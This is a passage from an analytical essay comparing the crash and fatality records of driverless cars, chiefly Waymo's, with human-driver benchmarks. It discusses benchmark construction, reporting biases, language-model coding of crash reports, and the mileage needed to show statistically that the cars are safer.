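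Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues match vehicle types, road types and locations in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. But crash rates also vary within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo's cars in San Francisco first drove in areas where people crashed less than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate for their mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the county average. Waymo therefore weights its human benchmark by where its cars drive.

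Comparing Waymo's benchmarks with those of Teoh and colleagues suggests how much location matters. Teoh's team used whole urbanized areas. They didn't correct for unreported crashes, so the middle column applies Waymo's correction to their figures.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | With the 1.47 correction | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
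| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two methods give similar benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the other. Much of the difference probably comes from comparing dense city streets with a much wider area. The benchmarks also cover different years, and Teoh and colleagues had to identify many California crashes by place name because coordinates were missing. Waymo's method is better in principle because it compares driving in the same places, but with the lower benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%.

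The mix of cities matters much less in the IIHS study. To calculate the overall human rate, Teoh and colleagues weight each city by how much people drive there. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

Some differences between the cars' driving and people's remain because nobody has suitable mileage data. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo's human mileage data is an annual average, so the company can't adjust for the time of day. About 41% of the driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If the cars do more night driving than people, the study understates their advantage. But 48% of the Waymo crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. More driving on slow streets would make serious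 crashes less likely.

### Which human drivers

The usual human benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A car that beats it crashes less than the drivers it might replace, but not necessarily less than sober, attentive ones. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but the second is much harder because it requires data on how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover as well as how many crashes they have.

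Suppose people are distracted for 40% of their miles and in 60% of their crashes. Attentive driving then accounts for 60% of the miles and 40% of the crashes, so its crash rate is 67% of the average. Removing the distracted drivers' crashes but not their miles would wrongly put that rate at 40%. Police records may show that a driver in a crash was distracted, but they don't show how many miles people drove while distracted.

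Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a "model driver" benchmark built from studies that recorded people's everyday driving. It adjusts the average crash rate using estimates of how much safer people are when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Waymo has compared its software with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. This comparison doesn't require mileage, but it covers only the conflicts that the researchers simulate.

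Researchers can also compare the cars with people in new vehicles, which have better safety features than the average car on the road. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, did this in a study of 25 million driverless miles, using human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as the new-car benchmark. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than the overall human benchmark and 86% fewer than the new-car benchmark. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. Most of Waymo's advantage therefore remained when its cars were compared with newer ones, even though the rounded figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general.

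### Involvement and fault

Most crash rates count every crash a car is in, whoever caused it. The rate therefore falls when a car avoids crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused, and rises when its odd driving, such as phantom braking, leads to crashes that are blamed on others.

Fault-based counts show how often the car creates the danger, but fault must be judged for human drivers too. Teoh and colleagues judged that the car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. The human rate of 4.06 includes crashes that the driver didn't cause. If one vehicle is mainly responsible for each crash and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, the human at-fault rate is about 2.3. Waymo's rate is 91% lower than that, whereas using the full human rate would give a reduction of 95%.

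Another way to measure responsibility is to use insurance claims, as Swiss Re did, because insurers pay for damage to others when their customer is liable. Claims can include crashes that nobody reported to the police, but they depend on whether people make a claim and how the law assigns liability.

### Comparing types of crash without mileage

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for these comparisons. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore asks whether automated cars, when they crash, are in the same kinds of crashes as human drivers, which can be studied without mileage data.

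Jang assembled 2,450 separate incidents from the federal reports for 2021 to 2026, from all companies. The national sample of police-reported human crashes ends in 2024, so only 828 of the incidents could be used in the comparison. Waymo records its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded its own as having a remote operator. Counting only cars with no operator as driverless gives 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's. Including cars with a remote operator raises the total to 576.

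Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each crash from the company's description, using the crash types in the human data. To deal with unequal reporting, Jang applied two tests. One kept crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other kept crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang accepted a difference between self-driving cars and human drivers only if it appeared under both tests.

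Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. These figures compare shares of crashes, so they don't show that driverless cars crash less often. If 5 of 100 crashes involve no other vehicle, the share is 5% whether the cars drove one million miles or a hundred million.

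Jang also compared how many vehicles struck another with how many were struck in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle. Without Waymo's crashes the ratio was similar, 0.143, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45.

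This ratio uses the number of times a car is struck as a stand-in for how much it drives. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues consider this kind of method "likely ill-suited" to automated cars because their driving could affect how often others hit them. If a car brakes abruptly and gets hit twice as often, its ratio falls by half even though it hits just as many vehicles. Jang found no sign of this, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary no more often than human-driven ones. But that check could miss a car that was still moving when its sudden braking caused the crash.

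Waymo's mileage data allows a better check. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 2 times and were rear-ended 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. They weren't rear-ended more often per mile than cars driven by people, so the ratio is low mainly because they rarely rear-end others. This check isn't possible for companies that don't publish their mileage.

### Towed cars and empty cars

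Jang's tests also showed how towing can distort a comparison. In the full set of incidents, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. A minor knock can disable a sensor, and a company may collect a car that a human driver would drive home, so the automated cars were towed more often without having suffered more damage.

When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes seemed to make up a share of serious crashes 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for people, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way a share 2.2 times as large. When only tows of the other vehicle counted, no backing crashes remained and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34. Researchers who use towing to measure severity could therefore mistake a company's policy on towing its own cars for a weakness in how they drive.

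Empty cars cause the opposite problem by making driverless crashes look less harmful. About 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody inside. Someone was injured in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with passengers, and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Leaving out the empty cars reduces the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the original gap. This estimate is based on only 167 driverless crashes, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

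Waymo responds that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is 82%, the same as for injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the advantage, though they may still make the injury figure look better.

Fewer people in cars can benefit the public, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, unless robotaxis add traffic. Suppose a robotaxi has a fifth of the human crash rate per mile but drives two miles for every human-driven mile it replaces. Crashes then fall by 60% instead of 80%. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. The limit is actually higher, since at a fifth of the human rate, robotaxis would have to drive five miles for each human mile replaced to cancel the benefit.

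### How far to trust the language model

The model assigned the right crash type in 74% of the cases that Jang could check against other fields in the reports. Its errors don't undermine the single-vehicle result, because it tended to put too many crashes in that category, and correcting them would make the share even smaller.

The turning result is less certain. The reports have no field that identifies these crashes, so Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. Even with this deliberately high count, driverless cars usually had a smaller share than people. But after adjusting the human crashes to match the conditions in which the automated cars drove, Jang could no longer rule out an equal or larger share.

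Because companies write the descriptions, the model's answers also reflected their point of view. Other fields in the reports indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Jang therefore used those fields for the rear-end ratio. When judging police reporting, the model similarly labeled 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as not reportable, because the descriptions left out the police. When Jang tested the model by adding or changing details that should have made no difference, its answer changed 18% of the time.

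Some of these problems will affect other studies too. Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a different language model to code 970 California reports from 2014 to 2026, and found that the largest group, 27%, was a type of rear-end crash. That fits the general pattern, but both studies used language models to code companies' accounts, so their results could share the same bias.

### What a fair comparison must disclose

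The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) turns many of these concerns into 15 recommendations. Researchers from universities, insurers, IIHS, Waymo and Cruise helped write it. Its detailed items are either required, meaning that a study should meet them wherever they apply and the data allows, or optional. The required items amount to the following minimum.

| Subject | What a study must disclose or do |
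|---|---|
| Question | State a specific question, including the crashes and human drivers it concerns |
| Data | Name the sources, their dates, how often they are updated and any sampling |
| Driving | State where the cars drove and whether a human supervised them |
| Reporting | Address differences in what companies and people report |
| Units | Use the same measures of crashes and driving on both sides |
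| Method | Describe the steps and any coding of reports, and explain any adjustments |
| Uncertainty | Identify its main sources and use suitable statistical tests |
| Limits | Discuss possible biases in the data and methods, and how far the results apply |
| Severity | Justify any conclusion about serious crashes drawn from minor ones |

Adjusting for differences in where and when the cars drive is only recommended. A study could apparently leave the bias in the highway example uncorrected and still meet that item's minimum, though it would have to disclose which roads it covered and discuss the bias. Road mix alone can produce a false 54% improvement, so readers should treat this adjustment as essential. Testing how the result changes under other reasonable choices is also optional, but the San Francisco benchmark and the 39 "maybe" crashes show why it is worth doing.

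Scanlon and colleagues also recommend giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to one million cuts it by only a quarter, although both add 250,000 miles.

Even with disclosure, a company can try many comparisons and publish the most flattering one. As its cars drive more miles, it has more cities, crash types and time periods to choose from. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish their benchmarks and methods before the cars have driven many miles, and let independent researchers examine the data.

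## What the crash records show

IIHS, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have each compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers and found that the driverless cars had far fewer crashes or claims. Other companies have published data on too few miles for a similar comparison.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues, in a study IIHS funded itself, started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had each filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, and two that had incomplete descriptions.

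That left 736 crashes. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, Cruise's in 50, Zoox's in 10 and other companies' in 10. Waymo's car had no human driver in it in 64 of its 89 crashes.

Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas covered 222 billion miles and had 4.06 crashes per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

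The results by city vary more. The table gives exact Poisson intervals, which account for chance variation in a small count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 0.42 to 0.96 |
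| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more | 0.13 to 3.7 |

The Austin result is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it means almost nothing. With one, Waymo would have had 48% fewer crashes than human drivers. San Francisco is a more serious exception, though IIHS's human crash rate there is probably too low for the dense streets where Waymo drove. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was still 76% lower than that of human drivers.

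Cyclists were the only group for which the study found no sign of improvement. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, and human drivers would have had about 2.5. The interval for the ratio of these two numbers runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much better than human drivers or much worse.

### Waymo's own figures

More than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after the period that IIHS studied. Waymo has published results for 271.3 million miles in five cities up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it reports, and the intervals again do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

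| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The city figures imply that one of the three most serious crashes happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The count of three could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and records the severity as unknown when it hasn't received the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

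The intervals leave out uncertainty about the benchmark, which matters most for injury crashes because Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. In a post of September 24, 2026, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming one injured person for each crash avoided. That figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 510.

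More driving has settled some of the doubts that the IIHS study left. In Austin, Waymo's cars have covered 21 million miles and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 68. Waymo's cars have injured cyclists in 9 crashes, compared with a benchmark of 65.

The results have also been stable. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Subtracting those figures from the June ones gives about 27 injury crashes in the latest three months, 83% fewer than the 161 expected at the human rate. This is approximate because Waymo may have revised its earlier data or benchmarks. Waymo recalled its cars during those months for driving into flooded lanes and closed construction zones, but the injury rate shows no sign of getting worse.

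### Which crashes the cars avoid

Kusano and colleagues, who are Waymo researchers, sorted crashes into eleven types in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell by more than chance would explain. Waymo has since applied their method to the longer record, with these results for injury crashes:

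| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Rear-end | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind, as in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study. The airbag data fit this explanation, since a car hit from behind often doesn't deploy its front airbags, and only about 13 of the 80 crashes in which an airbag opened involved an airbag in the Waymo car. If most of the rear-end crashes do happen this way, further improvement in Waymo's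 driving could prevent only some of the remaining injuries.

Waymo said that the IIHS study validated the company's analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, Claims Journal reported. That is partly true. Teoh and colleagues used a different human benchmark and handled minor crashes differently, so their agreement makes it less likely that either choice produced the result. But they took Waymo's mileage from the paper by Kusano and colleagues, and the two studies cover almost the same driving. Neither would reveal an error in the mileage or a crash that Waymo failed to report. A mileage error would have to be very large to explain the result, though, because Waymo's cars would match the human crash rate in the IIHS study only if they had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

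### Insurance claims

The Swiss Re study uses liability claims instead of police records or researchers' judgments about minor crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. The reported reductions of 88% and 92% imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

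The 95% interval for the reduction, based on only two injury claims, runs from about 71% to 99% if the human rate is treated as known. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. However, Waymo took part in the research.

### Cruise and Zoox

Cruise's record shows that Waymo's results don't apply to every robotaxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two companies in San Francisco and found that Cruise had the higher crash rate. At the time of the comparison, Waymo had reported about one million driverless miles in a pilot program and Cruise about three-quarters of a million in all.

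In the later IIHS data, too, Cruise's driverless cars probably had a higher crash rate than human drivers, although IIHS had no mileage from which to calculate Cruise's rate. The cars had 32 police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. To match the human rate that IIHS used there, they would have had to drive about 13 million miles. That is more than five times as many as Waymo's cars drove in the city in 2023, the last year in which Cruise operated without drivers. However, the human rate is for a wider and quieter area than the one where Cruise drove.

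The IIHS data contain 53 crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, 10 of them possibly reportable to police. None was recorded as driverless, so even with mileage data, these crashes would be of little help in judging how Zoox's cars drive without a human on board. These comparisons exclude robotaxis in China, such as Baidu's, because the federal reporting order covers only crashes in the United States.

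### Tesla's robotaxis

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" meant any crash that people would report to police, this would be weak evidence. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a driver would average about 1.5 such crashes over that distance and have a 21% chance of having none.

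*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight later crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in its first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened at about 5 mph or less during driverless service, and that the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Nobody can tell whether eight crashes is a lot without knowing the miles driven in each kind of operation.

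NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice from October, puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars, but we can't work out from that how far they have driven. NHTSA issued the notice in response to a petition about speeding in school zones. It lists no crashes, but it covers only the alleged speeding, not the fleet's full record.

The reports also vary in which events they include. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. Federal data list this as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A human driver who hit a pothole would rarely appear in police data.

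### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla has far more data on its Full Self-Driving software as used by ordinary owners, who must supervise it. Tesla says the software has one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. The blogger Motorhead (2026) disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counting 414 crashes off highways in which airbags deployed from January to September 2026, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%.

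Whether the cars became more dangerous depends on how much more people used the software. According to Tesla's reports, the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. Total miles would have to have grown about 2.5-fold for the crash rate on those roads to stay the same, and about 2.9-fold for the highway rate to do so. According to Motorhead, crashes grew faster than miles. Even a correct crash rate would measure how safe the software is with its supervisors' help.

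Outsiders also have trouble examining individual crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more cases in which Tesla's supervised systems were reportedly in use, but the federal records are redacted.

### Objections to the Waymo results

Quartz (2026) reports that some analysts object to Waymo's data because they come only from city roads the company has mapped in advance. This limits how far the results apply, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the human benchmarks are for the same cities and also leave out freeways. About 22% of the human crashes in the areas IIHS studied were on freeways, and none of the five cities in Waymo's data gets much snow.

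Results from one city may not carry over to the next either. Insurers account for this by giving a city's own record a weight between 0 and 1 and the average for all cities the remaining weight. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang calculated weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for four cities. If a city's crash rate so far is half the average and its weight is 0.46, the insurer would expect its future rate to be about 77% of the average. For a city where Waymo has never driven, the insurer would have only the average to use.

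Jang also argues that every software update creates a new risk, so a record from 2023 describes a different driver from the one on the road in 2024. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly combine data from different versions of a technology, and that its newer versions account for most of the miles. That is a fair defense of the average, but a dangerous new version could be on the road for some time before it noticeably changed an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

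Another criticism is that the cars may cause crashes by stopping unexpectedly. Waymo replies that its figures include every case in which someone hits a stopped Waymo car, but they leave out crashes in which nothing touches the car. If two drivers collide while trying to get around a stalled robotaxi, Waymo's crash count doesn't change. This rule is reasonable because police data also leave out human-driven vehicles that cause a crash without being touched. But if robotaxis block traffic more often than people do, the comparison will make them look somewhat safer than they are.

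### What the total says about unforeseen conditions

All these ratios include crashes in unforeseen conditions, so they measure the whole sum in the break-even formula, not its separate parts. The sum is 0.32 for police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, and 0.18 for injury crashes and 0.05 for serious ones in Waymo's newer figures.

The figure for serious crashes limits how much more dangerous Waymo's cars can have been than human drivers in unforeseen conditions. Suppose that 5% of serious human crashes happen in such conditions. Human drivers would then have about 2.9 of these crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes happened in unforeseen conditions, its cars would be about as dangerous as human drivers in those conditions and far safer in all others. Allowing for chance, they could be up to three times as dangerous in unforeseen conditions.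 If only 1% of serious human crashes happen in such conditions, the cars could be about 5 times as dangerous in them, or up to about 15 times allowing for chance.

The skeptic of 2020 judged self-driving cars against sober drivers. That comparison is still indirect, but Waymo's lead over the average driver is large. Sober, attentive drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo's cars in the IIHS study. Leaving out every death in an alcohol-impaired crash lowers the national death rate by only about 30%.

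So at least one company's cars are probably safer than sober drivers on the streets where they operate. That contradicts the skeptic's prediction only if the cars became this safe without learning to handle unusual situations, but Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations people face for its crash rates to be so low. This is plausible, but its examples, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a driver running a red light, are situations every developer expects.

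The record is much stronger evidence against the broader claim that a car must handle everything it meets before it can be safer than people. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, drove into flooded lanes and stalled in a power cut, but their injury rate stayed far below the human benchmark throughout. To stay below it, they only had to avoid injuring people in most of the situations they handled badly, which they have done so far.

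### Rules, learning and other causes

The crash records can't show whether written rules or learned models are responsible for the reduction in crashes, because Waymo's cars use both. The cars differ from human drivers in many other ways, any of which could account for part of the reduction. They have lidar and detailed maps, they don't get drunk or tired, they can get help from remote staff, and Waymo decides where they drive.

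Comparing companies doesn't isolate the cause either. Cruise seems to have done worse than Waymo in San Francisco, but the two fleets differed in far more than their control software. Tesla relies more on end-to-end learning, but it also uses different sensors, and there is no comparable crash rate for its robotaxis.

A better test would run two versions of the software in otherwise identical cars on the same streets. Suppose one version has Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other has 20% fewer. Each version would have to drive about 530 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's whole fleet would need about five years to cover that distance for both versions, and Waymo would have to leave both unchanged throughout.

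## Why fatal crashes are harder to compare

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show that they injure people less often than human drivers do, but not far enough to show the same for deaths. In 2013, US traffic caused 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet has to drive about 70 times as far for its death rate to be estimated as precisely as its injury rate. A low injury rate also doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a few very severe ones.

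### Miles without a death

Suppose people cause *h* deaths per mile. A car that is exactly as dangerous would average *hn* deaths over *n* miles, and its chance of having none is e^(−*hn*). To claim with 95% confidence that a car with no deaths is safer than people, that chance must be no more than 5%. Setting it at 5% gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *h* ≈ 3 / *h*

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, made this figure well known. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also noted that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough.

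The requirement rises with every death. The table repeats the calculation for a fleet that has had some.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring a death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so getting within 20% of the true rate takes about 96 deaths. A car as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to be involved in that many. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance. For a car that is 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, which they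 called "almost ludicrous".

Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles in the spring of 2026, roughly nine times the pace of the fleet RAND imagined. At that pace, it would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles. A large safety advantage can be shown much sooner than a small one. Two or fewer deaths in a car's first 578 million miles would be enough to show that it was safer than human drivers, and a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of meeting that standard. Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027. It gets these miles by running a taxi service, so RAND's conclusion that nobody can prove a car's safety by test-driving it before release still holds.

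Kalra and Paddock also warn that the human death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.19 in 2024. At those rates, the zero-death requirement is 173 million, 275 million and 252 million miles, respectively. Chance variation has little effect on the national rate, which is based on more than 30,000 deaths a year. The larger uncertainty is which human rate applies to the streets where the self-driving cars operate.

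### The stopping rule in ISO 21448

Road tests of a single feature use the same reasoning. An annex to ISO 21448, the standard for situations that a car's design can't cope with, gives an example for automatic emergency braking, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out in steps:

1. Choose a dangerous behavior, in this case braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision.
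2. Find how far people drive, on average, between rear-end collisions. The system must go at least that far between unnecessary brakings.
3. Multiply the distance by a safety factor if more caution is needed.
4. Assume that the events are independent and happen at a constant rate, and convert the target into a test distance.

Suppose people have one rear-end collision per 2 million miles and the engineers choose a safety factor of 2. The system must then average at least 4 million miles between unnecessary brakings. If testers see none, they can stop after about 12 million miles, three times the target.

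Testers have to choose the test distance in advance. Suppose they see one case of unnecessary braking in the first 12 million miles and decide to continue to 19 million, the distance that would have been enough if they had planned to allow one. A system that just misses the target then has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. Waymo says it publishes its human benchmarks first and makes a comparison only when earlier calculations indicate it has enough miles, which reduces this problem.

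For higher levels of automation, the same steps lead to test distances that nobody could drive. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that about as much road testing "seems appropriate" for Level 3 systems as for Level 2. That may be practical, but it doesn't follow from the formula, since a Level 3 system has no human supervisor to catch its mistakes. In a review funded by the car supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues found that every method they reviewed for shortening road tests had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

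### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

A two-car collision that kills three people can be counted as three deaths, one fatal crash or two vehicles in a fatal crash. RAND's calculation uses deaths, although deaths in the same crash aren't independent events. As with other crashes, a fleet's record is comparable to the human rate of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. The human rates below come from the federal figures for 2024.

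| What is counted | Human rate per 100 million miles | Expected over 271.3 million miles | Known for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 1.19 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Fatal crashes | 1.10 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Passenger vehicles in fatal crashes | at least 1.27 | at least 3.4 | 2 |

The last rate is a minimum because it divides passenger vehicles by the miles of all vehicles, including trucks and motorcycles.

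The first of the two crashes happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. According to *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, an anonymous online list, a Tesla going about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car at a red light, and one person died.

The second crash was in Tempe on September 14, 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, an empty Waymo car with its turn signal on was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passenger car struck the rider and drove off. Police later found that driver, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

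A third death happened after the period the table covers. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

There may have been more than two fatal crashes up to June 2026, but probably not many more. Waymo reports only three crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Tempe is next to Phoenix, so both known fatal crashes fit that count, and at most one more crash could have been fatal unless a police report was missing.

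With a count of two, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the 3.4 vehicles expected at the human rate gives a ratio between 0.07 and 2.1. Waymo's cars could therefore be in anywhere from 93% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about twice as many. If the true count is three, the ratio is between 0.18 and 2.5.

These ratios use a national human rate, which includes freeways and country roads. If the human rate is higher where Waymo drives, its record would look better. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injury or death. If more than about one in eight of those would have been fatal, the expected number of fatal crashes would be above 7.2, and Waymo's two would be significantly fewer. Waymo has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes but doesn't compare its cars with them yet, because it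 has driven too few miles for a significant result.

In the accounts of all three crashes, another driver set off the collision, which suggests counting only the fatal crashes that Waymo's cars caused. That count appears to be zero so far. If one passenger-vehicle driver were mainly responsible for every fatal crash, human drivers would have caused about 3.0 over 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would then have a 5% chance of causing none, which is almost exactly the 95% threshold. This calculation overstates the evidence because motorcyclists, truck drivers and pedestrians cause some fatal crashes, which lowers the number expected from passenger-vehicle drivers. The account of the Tempe crash is also Waymo's own, and this test was chosen after seeing the data, which makes it easier to pass.

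### Inferring deaths from injuries

Because deaths are so few, one approach is to assume that fatal crashes fall in proportion to injury crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would have 3.4 fatal crashes for every 1,024 injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, or about one in 300. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would correspond to about 0.6 fatal ones. The actual number is at least two. If the assumption were true, the chance of two or more would be about 13%, so it could still be true.

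The assumption looks weaker for serious crashes. At the national rate, about 6% of the 58 serious human crashes would be fatal, but two of Waymo's three serious crashes apparently were. Three crashes is a very small sample, and the local share may be higher than 6%. But the difference may also be real. A careful car can prevent most crashes that begin with its own mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining crashes may involve someone else doing something extreme, such as driving at 95 mph through a city.

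If a technology caused some people to die who would otherwise have been seriously injured, counting injuries alone would make it look safer. Waymo therefore counts serious injuries and deaths together, but the combined count can't show whether deaths have fallen. For example, a fleet whose only serious crashes were three fatal ones would have the 95% reduction that Waymo reports, even though human drivers in its place would have had only slightly more than three fatal crashes.

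### Replaying old crashes and simulating new ones

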